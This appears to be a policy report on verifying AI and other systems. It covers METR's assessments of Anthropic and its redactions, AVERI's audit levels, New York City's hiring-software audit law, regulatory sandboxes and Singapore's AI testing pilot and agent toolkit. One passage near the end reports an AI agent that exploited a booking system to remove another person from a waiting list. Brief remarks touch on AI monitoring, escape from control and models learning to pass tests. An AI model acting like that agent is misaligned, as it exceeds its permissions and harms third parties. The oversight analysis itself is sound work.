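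A much deeper study followed on 5 November, in which METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This bears directly on whether companies could keep a promise to slow down. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team worked inside the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and put in the hours of roughly 2.5 full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. By the earlier calculation, fifteen random interviews would reveal a problem known to one employee in ten about 79% of the time, compared with 10% for the single interview in 2025.

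METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used an index of many test scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

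The index alone is therefore compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling. METR settled near the middle partly because of other evidence it had seen inside the company, most of which is missing from the public version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

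METR had at least corrected a fault of its spring pilot, because it now had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The hidden categories included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence, much of which METR says could plausibly be read in several ways.

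Anthropic has a serious reason for the cuts. If its researchers have found a cheaper way to train models, a detailed account would help competitors catch up and might accelerate the whole industry, which the company says it wants to slow down. But Anthropic alone decided which cuts this reason justified. The UK House of Commons committee on business and science asked to see the missing material. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She accepted that the cuts make it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

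Some evidence suggests that what companies keep private tends to be less reassuring than what they publish. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Together with the withheld examples about monitoring, this is the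 second case in one report where the full text was more worrying than the published one. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they give outsiders reason not to assume that redactions are neutral.

Bot Mutiny also describes an unfinished check. METR had planned to verify how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this part midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The disclosure is to METR's credit, but such offers will continue because evaluators and AI companies recruit from the same small group of specialists.

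### From reviews to audits

METR's reviews have ended in an expert opinion. An audit normally compares a company's conduct with an agreed standard, and no such standard yet exists for the largest risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Companies rarely make claims about risk in a standard form that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on existing tests. Cotra thinks that evaluators can't develop standards if everyone has to rely on their private judgement. The November cuts therefore did more harm than it first appears, because they withheld the evidence from other researchers who might have worked out a better method, as well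 as from the public.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, has proposed a common scale for audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit deserves. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and have to accept much of what the company tells them. At levels 2 and 3, they see more of the organisation and take less on trust. Level 4 is continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, which is roughly what a treaty between rival states would need. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

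The scale is useful because it separates the depth of an audit from its result. The statement "METR agrees that the risk is low" is stronger evidence if METR spent eleven weeks inside the company than if it read a single report. METR's 2025 review was probably at level 1. The November assessment went deeper, but it was far below level 4 because Anthropic could end any part of it. AVERI plans its own pilot audits, but until they produce results, METR's reviews are the best available guide to how the lower levels work in practice.

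In July, Illinois enacted a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, before there was a standard for those audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the requirement as the first in any US state. Comparable laws in California and New York concentrate on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents, which the companies write themselves, so Illinois has gone further towards relying on outside audits. Legislators, customers and insurers are likely to worry less after a clean audit, whatever level of assurance it provides. New York City had similar trouble when it required audits of hiring software before standards for them existed.

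METR's November study took about 27 person-weeks and answered one main question about one company. Answering four questions of that size every year for each of five developers would take about 550 person-weeks, or roughly twelve auditors working full time. The salaries would be trivial for companies of this size, but it would be much harder to find twelve people who understand frontier training and neither own shares in the companies nor hope to work for them. Less demanding audits would need fewer specialists, but might involve only reading the company's own report once a year.

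### How much the reviews have tested

Supporters of voluntary reviews can point to a clear trend toward more access. In the autumn of 2025, METR read documents that Anthropic selected and interviewed one employee. A year later, it had a team inside the company and the right to disclose cuts, and Anthropic had given up its veto over publication. METR has also begun to work inside other companies. In 2026, it and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its agents. Each round gave the companies evidence that they could let outsiders in without disaster. Similarly, the nuclear powers measured each other's explosions in 1988 and then wrote the methods they had rehearsed into a treaty.

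The trend looks less favourable if one follows what reached the public.

| METR's publication | What METR could examine | The companies' control over it | What they cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 review | Unredacted risk report, internal documents, written answers, one interview | Anthropic could check the text before publication | Nothing from the review; small, marked passages from Anthropic's report |
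| Four-company pilot, May 2026 | Internal models with their full chain of thought; private information on use and monitoring | No approval of the public report, but each could cut its own information or leave silently | Some details that supported key claims, without a note |
| 20 October 2026 review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto it or cut any part | Nothing |
| 5 November 2026 assessment | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Anthropic could cut any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

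Anthropic cut nothing from the two reviews that relied mainly on its written reports, but it cut a great deal from the one with the deepest access. This is to be expected, since evaluators who see more secrets have more that they can't publish. With deeper access, readers still have to trust someone, but now it is METR rather than Anthropic. For most people that is an improvement, because METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic in public, though it would be a bigger improvement if someone could occasionally check METR's work.

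Gyges goes further, arguing that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic at all. He argues that it has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI companies (which METR discloses), and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. An accountant with similar ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit. He especially criticizes the comparison with banks, whose supervisors have legal authority.

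Gyges's "at all" is too strong. In 2025 METR got Anthropic to correct a false assurance about training, and in May 2026 it publicly rejected Anthropic's evidence, both without legal authority. But Gyges is right about the authority, and the abandoned check on computing power is the best evidence for his view. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason to drop it, but an inspector who has to stop when the company says so can't tell whether the reason is innocent. So far no company has agreed to terms that would let the inspector continue. These reviews have covered only companies that volunteered. They have shown that capable outsiders can find honest mistakes when a company wants them found, but they haven't tested what happens when a company resists.

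Illinois can require those companies to undergo an audit, but it can't ensure that the auditors are good at detecting concealment. A voluntary pilot could test that skill. Anthropic could allow a few employees to withhold a relevant document, alter a survey result or leave a known incident out of the records, without telling the evaluators which. METR would carry out its normal review, and both sides would count how many of the planted problems it found. Some of these problems should be ones that only an interview could reveal, because a dishonest company would be careful about its documents. Anthropic has already run exercises of this kind on its models, and its managers would risk little by being tested the same way.

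Before 2028, Illinois could also try a partial solution to the problem of secret evidence. A second evaluator with the same access could analyse the hidden material without seeing METR's answer, and the two could publish only their conclusions. If both found a factor of about two, the public would have good reason to believe it, whereas results of 1.2 and 2.8 would show how much the answer depends on who analyses the evidence.

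## New York City's audit law for hiring software

New York City began enforcing compulsory audits of one kind of AI in July 2023, more than four years before Illinois will. Its Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen applicants for jobs and candidates for promotion. The city went from public comment to enforcement without a pilot. Researchers then found few published audits and could not tell how many were missing. When state auditors rechecked 32 companies, they found at least 17 potential violations where the city had found one.

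### What employers have to do

The City Council passed the law by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021, according to Fortune (2021). The text, New York City Council's *Int. No. 1894-A*, covers tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation. It applies only if the employer uses this output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The law could cover a program that ranks applicants by their résumés, but not a spreadsheet or a junk-mail filter.

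An employer must have an independent auditor test a covered tool for racial and sex bias before using it and every year after that, and must publish a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell applicants who live in the city that it will be used and what it will assess. A general notice on the company's careers page is enough. Applicants can ask for a different selection process, but *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) notes that the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

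The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) started enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after two delays. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The law requires a hiring tool to be audited before employers use it, but it doesn't forbid using a biased one. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Some news coverage gave a different impression. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 news report saying that companies would have to prove their software "isn't sexist or racist".

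### The impact ratio

The rules DCWP (2023) adopted require auditors to calculate impact ratios. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.28, so the impact ratio for women is 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

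With so few applicants, a ratio of 0.70 could be due to chance. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 1.04. With ten times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.62 to 0.79. DCWP has no specific requirement for statistical significance and leaves the auditor to decide whether there is enough data.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A program that chose at random from a large pool would have a ratio close to 1 for every group but would be useless to the employer.

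Another omission is how the employer uses the tool. When a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median. An employer may only be interested in the very top scores, where the difference between groups can be much larger, as in this invented example:

| Applicants counted | Men, out of 100 | Women, out of 100 | Impact ratio for women |
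|---|---|---|---|
| Those who score above the median | 52 | 48 | 0.92 |
| Those with the ten highest scores, whom the employer interviews | 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The employer would have to publish the 0.92 but not the 0.25. It may also rely on an audit that combines data from many companies hiring for different jobs, if it contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time. The employer's own ratio could be much worse than the combined one.

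Missing data can hide a difference too. Some applicants don't state their sex or race, and DCWP doesn't let auditors guess. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 men, 34 of 100 women, and 5 of 50 people who left the question about sex blank. The published ratio for women would be 0.85, but if all 50 were women, the true ratio would be 0.65. Gerchick and her colleagues, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), analysed 116 audits and found that missing data could often have concealed a ratio below 0.8.

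Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports Wright and colleagues studied, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The audits don't have to cover age or disability, an omission that Alexandra Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, criticised before the law took effect.

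### Why nobody could count the violations

Wright and colleagues drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that hire Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell students searched for the employers' audits and notices as if they were looking for work. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, checking its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask whether anything was missing.

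The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 employers had published both. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

Fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit, but the rest may not have broken the law. Some probably used no such software. Others may have used it in a way the law doesn't cover, because DCWP's rules leave employers much discretion. A tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore applies if an employer gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each, but not if it gives the score 30% and the interviews 35% each. An outsider can't see these weights, and the employer may never have written them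 down.

Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The researchers could count the employers that had complied, but not the employers the law applied to. If 10% of the 391 employers used covered tools, the 18 with reports would be 46% of those the law applied to, but if 60% did, the 18 would be 8%. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

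The published reports are probably not typical. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it.

Employers have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Wright and colleagues calculate that a year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published impact ratio below 0.8 would help the plaintiff. As with nuclear inspections in Iraq, outsiders could examine only what the operator had chosen to declare.

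### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies.

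Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the problems concerned the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Their firm sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account agrees with DLA Piper's on the main numbers. They also report that the 32 companies came from a list, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU, of employers that had published an audit. DCWP's review therefore left out employers that had published nothing, where the most serious violations would be.

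The city relied on complaints to find violations, even though applicants often have no way of knowing that software has scored them. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports two complaints in two years. Even people who wanted to complain had trouble doing so. Only three of the state auditors' 12 test calls to the city's 311 hotline reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP). An operator told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of the violation.

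DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely mainly on complaints. But it had received two complaints and missed most of the problems in the audits it read, so it would have seen little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common. When DCWP judged possible violations, it did not use its formal investigation workbook or consult the city's technology office, although both were available.

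The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and sometimes ask employers to demonstrate their tools. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare.

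Enforcement may have become stricter in 2026. The new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission, where he was known for aggressive cases, and the mayor has given DCWP more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, names algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. More staff should help DCWP read published audits properly, but it still needs a way to find employers that use covered tools and haven't published audits.

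The New York City Council has also ordered a study, in *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). A summary of the original bill, *NYC Council Introduction 1066* (2024), describes a study of the city's own civil service, so the findings may reveal little about private employers.

### What a pilot could have exposed

Almost twenty months passed between the council's vote and the start of enforcement. DCWP held two rounds of public comment in that time and could have run a pilot as well.

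DCWP could have cheaply tested the definition of a covered tool by describing a dozen realistic uses of hiring software to lawyers at 20 companies and asking which ones the law covered. Wide disagreement would have shown that the definition was unclear. If the lawyers agreed but could exempt most tools by changing how much weight employers gave the tools' output, the definition was too easy to avoid.

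A pilot could also have compared auditors. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. DCWP doesn't approve auditors, and it set no requirements for the test data an auditor may use when an employer has too few records. If three auditors had examined the same tool separately, the differences between their ratios would have shown how much these choices affect the results. The pilot would also have shown how often auditors could not get the data they needed, since most employers lease their tools from vendors, on whom the law places no duties.

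DCWP's own work would have been the easiest part to test. The 12 phone calls that revealed problems in the complaints system in 2025 would have worked just as well in 2022. Before the public depended on its staff, DCWP could also have had them review audit reports with planted errors to measure how many violations they missed.

Volunteers would have been less useful for learning how employers behave when an audit goes badly. Employers that expected poor ratios would probably have stayed away unless the city could promise to keep the results confidential and out of court.

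Better evidence might not have changed the law, either, because its narrow coverage was partly a political choice. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that found industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool. Some critics also saw the danger without a pilot, including Givens, who warned in 2021 that the audits could give vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products (Insurance Journal, 2021).

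### The case for starting with a law

A voluntary trial might never have produced as much evidence as the law did. Employers have good financial reasons not to find out that their software is biased, and even stronger reasons not to publish it. The law gave auditors paying customers, and by November 2024 Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 public reports. It also gave the Cornell researchers and the Comptroller something to study. Despite their criticism, Wright and colleagues think the law is making employers measure what their tools do and consider whether they need them. One company told them it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to for jobs in New York.

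The law was less effective at preserving this evidence. No central collection of audits existed, so Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours searching for them. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results were lost unless somebody had saved a copy.

These benefits came from making the audits compulsory, and the city could have done that while starting small, as Google did with website certificates. For the first year, it could have required only the largest employers to submit their audits to DCWP in confidence and to report every tool they used to score or rank applicants, whether they thought the law covered it, and why. Auditors would still have had customers, and DCWP would have known how many employers were claiming an exemption and on what grounds. It could then have corrected the definition and set standards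 for auditors before extending the law to everyone else. Job seekers would have waited a year longer for public audits, but Wright's students could rarely find one even with half an hour to search.

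## Regulatory sandboxes and Singapore's trial of AI testing

Employers in New York had good reason to avoid a voluntary trial of bias audits, because a bad result could have helped somebody sue them. A regulatory sandbox reduces this fear because the regulator adjusts the rules for selected firms while they test a product. The UK opened the first one to financial companies in 2016, and the EU now requires its members to provide sandboxes for AI. In most sandboxes, regulators and companies test a product or the rules that apply to it, and assume that the methods of checking work. In 2025, Singapore ran a less common kind of trial that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testers to learn how such testing should be done.

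### From application to exit

A firm that wants to offer financial services in the UK generally needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the national regulator. Investors can be reluctant to fund a start-up without it. The FCA's sandbox offers a quicker, limited authorisation, so the firm can try its idea on a small number of real customers.

The firm first submits a testing plan. It has to convince the FCA that its idea is new, would benefit consumers, belongs to UK financial services, needs a sandbox test and is ready for one. According to the FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox*, staff take two to three weeks to decide whether an application deserves a full assessment. A panel of senior officials then takes another 8 to 12 weeks to accept or reject it, and rejected firms can't appeal.

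An accepted firm gets a case officer, who helps it design the test. It usually also gets a restricted authorisation, which limits its business to the volume in the testing plan. The FCA can waive some of its rules, give the firm individual guidance, or promise in a letter not to take enforcement action.

In return, the firm has to protect its customers. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) gives examples from the first year. Some firms had a qualified adviser review software-generated financial advice. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee a full refund if the money went missing. Every firm also needed a plan for ending its test early with minimal harm to customers, and one used its plan when too few people signed up.

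Testing normally lasts about six months. The firm then reports its results and, if the test went well, asks the FCA to lift the restrictions. In the first two rounds the FCA received 146 applications and accepted 50, and 41 of those firms reached the testing stage. About a third of the firms that tested in the first round substantially changed their business model before a wider launch. One firm sent pounds to South Africa through a digital currency, and every transfer arrived within an hour, at a better rate than any competitor it checked. Tests of digital currency transfers also exposed risks, such as swings in the currency's value during a transfer. The FCA learned a good deal about these products, but the tests were not designed to measure how often its own staff missed a problem.

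### What the sandbox did for firms

More than 50 countries have copied the FCA's scheme, mostly without evidence that it worked. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) was the first systematic study of whether the scheme helped firms raise money. Three of the four researchers worked at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks.

The researchers used a commercial database of investments from 2014 to mid-2019 and found usable records for 56 start-ups that joined in the first five rounds. Because the firms joined at different times, the researchers could compare those already in the sandbox with those that would join later. The FCA had selected both groups, so this comparison is less affected by differences between firms it would accept and firms it would reject. They also compared 54 of the start-ups with 158 firms that had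 never joined, matched by age, industry, location, business status and the chief executive's sex.

In the two years after joining, firms raised about 15% more capital than firms that had not yet joined, or $700,000 more by the study's estimate. The chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, compared with an average of 6.1%. If quarters are independent, the chance of raising money at least once in two years rises from about 40% (1 − 0.939^8) to about 54% (1 − 0.908^8). The matched comparison gave similar results. By early 2022, about 75% of the sandbox firms were still in business, compared with about 60% of the matched firms.

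The 15% figure is less reliable than it looks. Firms raised nothing in about 94% of quarters, and since zero has no logarithm, the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. With so many zeros, the percentage depends partly on whether amounts are in dollars or millions of dollars. The increase in the chance of raising money doesn't have this problem, and the effect was also positive in other statistical models.

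The gains were largest for young and small firms, and for money from foreign and first-time investors, who presumably knew least about the firms. Funding was already higher in the first quarter after a firm joined, when most tests could not have finished, so many investors were probably responding more to the FCA's choice of firm than to any test result. Cornelli and colleagues accept that selection may work as a "stamp of approval". The FCA discourages applications that seek an endorsement, but it can't stop investors from treating admission as one.

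The researchers acknowledge that admission to the sandbox was not random. A firm may have joined just as its product was becoming attractive to investors anyway. Comparing firms that narrowly got in with firms that narrowly missed out would have been a fairer test, but the researchers could not do this because the FCA doesn't publish the names of rejected applicants.

A bigger limitation for verification is that the study measures only benefits to firms. The researchers considered it too early to evaluate the effect on consumers and did not try to measure whether supervision improved. A sandbox that let harmful products through might still attract investors and keep firms in business. To find out whether supervision improved, the FCA would need to know how often serious problems appeared after a successful test, and whether firms that had been through the sandbox caused fewer of them than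 comparable firms that had not.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its strictest general requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as software that recommends employees for promotion or controls an insulin pump. Before selling one, a company must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets those requirements. Article 57 of the Act requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox. States may set one up jointly or take part in an existing one.

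The original deadline was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the EU published a law amending the Act nine days before that date. The amendments gave member states until 2 August 2027, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

Running a sandbox takes skilled staff, whom companies also want to hire. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists building that capacity as one of three main challenges, along with coordinating between states and attracting companies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning, based on financial sandboxes, that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits.

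The Act tries to attract companies by protecting them from fines. A company that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith can't receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act in the sandbox. It is still liable for any damage it causes to others. This protection would have addressed only part of the New York employers' worry, since a rejected applicant could still sue.

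The same protection could be useful in a trial of AI verification. A data-centre owner might let a regulator install network taps if an honest mistake in its declarations would lead, at worst, to an order to correct them. The good-faith condition matters because without it a company could join the trial to hide forbidden work and then claim immunity. Like other trials with volunteers, this one would reveal more about false alarms than about missed violations.

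At the end of the sandbox, the authority gives the company an exit report on the sandbox's activities and lessons. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the bodies that later assess the system must take this report "positively into account" to speed up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. Under the EU AI Act, the report becomes public only if both the company and the authority explicitly agree.

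A later assessor may therefore rely on the exit report and look less closely at a system because the sandbox staff were satisfied with it. That is sensible if the staff are good at finding faults, but Article 57 doesn't require anyone to measure how good they are.

### Spain's early sandbox

Spain set up a regulatory sandbox for AI before EU law required one. The sandbox originated in a royal decree of November 2023, according to AESIA (2025), the national agency that supervises AI. The government invited applications in December 2024 and chose 12 high-risk systems from 41 proposals. Work began in April 2025, and two months later the government appointed 40 independent experts to advise the participants.

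Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026), in *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox*, describes three main phases. Companies first received training on what the Act required of them. They then examined their systems and adapted them, and finally went through a check of whether the systems complied. AESIA describes these checks as simulated conformity assessments, so passing one did not clear a system for sale. Eleven systems had completed the programme when it closed on 12 June 2026. (The ministry gives the number of applications as 44.)

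The main product was a set of guides that officials had drafted before the trial. Participants used them while adapting their systems, which showed where the guides needed improvement. In December 2025 AESIA published two introductory guides, thirteen technical ones and a tool with checklists for the Act's obligations. The technical guides cover subjects such as risk management, human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents. None is binding, and the agency planned to revise them after the EU amended the Act.

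This work was useful because the official technical standards for the Act were not ready and small companies needed something to follow. It also shows roughly how long such a scheme takes. Companies took part for 14 months, but 31 months passed between the decree and the closing ceremony. A government that started from nothing in late 2026 and worked at Spain's pace might miss even the new deadline.

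Spain tested its guidance more thoroughly than its assessment method. The ministry's closing announcement doesn't give the number of systems that initially failed the simulated check or the faults that assessors found, which would have helped other companies prepare. Officials could also have given the same system to two teams of assessors to see whether they agreed, or asked a volunteer to leave out a required safeguard without telling the assessors. The eleven systems that completed the process show that cooperative companies can get through it with a lot of help, but not whether an assessor would notice a system that should fail.

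### Singapore's test of the testers

In February 2025, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit it owns, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that the pilot matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from Singapore and eight other places and represented ten industries, including banking and healthcare. Twelve of the applications were for an organisation's own staff, and five were for people outside it.

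The AI Verify Foundation kept the exercise close to real conditions by accepting only applications that were in use or intended for use, and excluding proofs of concept. Testers had to be independent of whoever had built or deployed the application, and had to test the whole application, not just the language model inside it. A hospital chatbot, for instance, might use an excellent model and still give bad advice because it retrieves an out-of-date guideline. The testing took place between March and May 2025.

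Testers rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check whether public-facing applications produced offensive or dangerous material. They mostly wrote test questions for each application. Many added red-team attacks or simulated conversations to cover unusual situations. No participant had suitable test data at the start, so people had to create it, often with help from AI.

Grading the answers well was harder. The two most popular methods were human review and grading by a second language model. Human reviewers can't read enough answers to test a large application, but a model may grade badly, and two testers may use models that grade differently.

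Suppose an application gives 1,000 answers, of which 20 (2%) are wrong. One tester's judge flags 18 of the wrong answers and 49 (5%) of the correct ones, so the tester reports an error rate of 6.7%. A second tester's judge flags the same 18 but only about 10 (1%) of the correct answers, so the tester reports 2.8%. A company that wanted a good result would hire the second tester, who in this case is also more accurate, though the company would have no way to know that. The AI Verify Foundation recommends checking a judge's decisions against those of human experts before using it widely.

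The pilot also found that testing only the final answer can be inadequate. An application may look something up, summarise it and pass the summary to another program, and checking each stage helps the tester find where a mistake began. The foundation considers such checks necessary for AI agents.

The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants wanted different testers to reach the same result on the same system. They also asked for common standards and a way to accredit testing firms. These participants had just done the work, and they evidently did not think results were comparable yet. The foundation's summary gives no rate of agreement between testers and no count of the faults they missed. The pilot was good for collecting methods and finding practical problems, but a second round would have to measure how well the methods work.

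Singapore has also run a more typical scheme. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) summarises a sandbox in which Google and government agencies tried out agents for work such as social assistance. The main question was whether the agents were useful and what risks they brought.

| Scheme | What it tried out | What the organisers published |
|---|---|---|
| FCA sandbox | Financial products and business models | General lessons and the names of accepted firms |
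| Spain's AI sandbox | Guidance on the AI Act, and systems' compliance with it | Guides and checklists |
| Singapore's agents sandbox with Google | AI agents for public services | A summary of benefits and risks |
| Singapore's assurance pilot | Ways of testing AI applications | A report and 17 case studies |

If a product passes a sandbox test, either the product is sound or the test missed a fault, and the organisers can't tell which without separate evidence about the test. In a trial of a checking tool, they can get that evidence by including products with known faults. Singapore's pilot was the only one of the four that focused mainly on testing methods, but it didn't include such products.

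### From the pilot to accreditation

In January 2026, soon after the pilot, IMDA released its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines that drew on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. The draft had covered four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. Singapore also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* describes the standard's purpose as making test results reproducible and comparable, which is close to what the pilot's participants had requested.

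The pilot continued as a permanent sandbox. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact*. The latest 13 cases included a chatbot that advises junior hospital doctors and one that gives emotional support to children.

On 14 October IMDA announced a second kit, for testing AI agents. It covers the tools an agent used, the information it saw, the decisions it made and whether it respected its permissions (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). A recent incident shows why testers need to check more than the final result. An agent asked to book a gym class in Australia found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have recorded a success.

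The foundation announced the first five accredited testing firms on the same day. AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026) lists them as AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only the kinds of testing in which a firm has demonstrated competence. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns customers that it does not guarantee a tested system is safe, and that a test doesn't cover later changes.

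These limits are sensible and clearly stated, but customers may overlook them, as investors may have overlooked the FCA's view of endorsements. Four of the five firms had also tested applications in the latest round of the sandbox. This is natural in a small industry, and experience is a good qualification, but it means that firms that helped develop the methods were among the first approved to use them.

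The foundation assesses a firm's technical work against guidelines such as the starter kit, along with its finances, record and capacity. The published criteria do not include a test of whether the firm can find planted faults, but the foundation could add one fairly cheaply when the first accreditations come up for renewal.

### Criticisms of sandboxes

A regulator that chooses participants may give them an unfair advantage. If admission alone helps a firm raise money, an equally good competitor that the FCA rejects is worse off. The application process may also favour firms that can afford lawyers. Finextra's *Want to join the FCA sandbox?* reports on a survey in which participants broadly supported the scheme but found applying difficult, particularly if they had no experience of financial regulation. The EU's exit reports could give participants a further advantage by speeding up their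 assessment.

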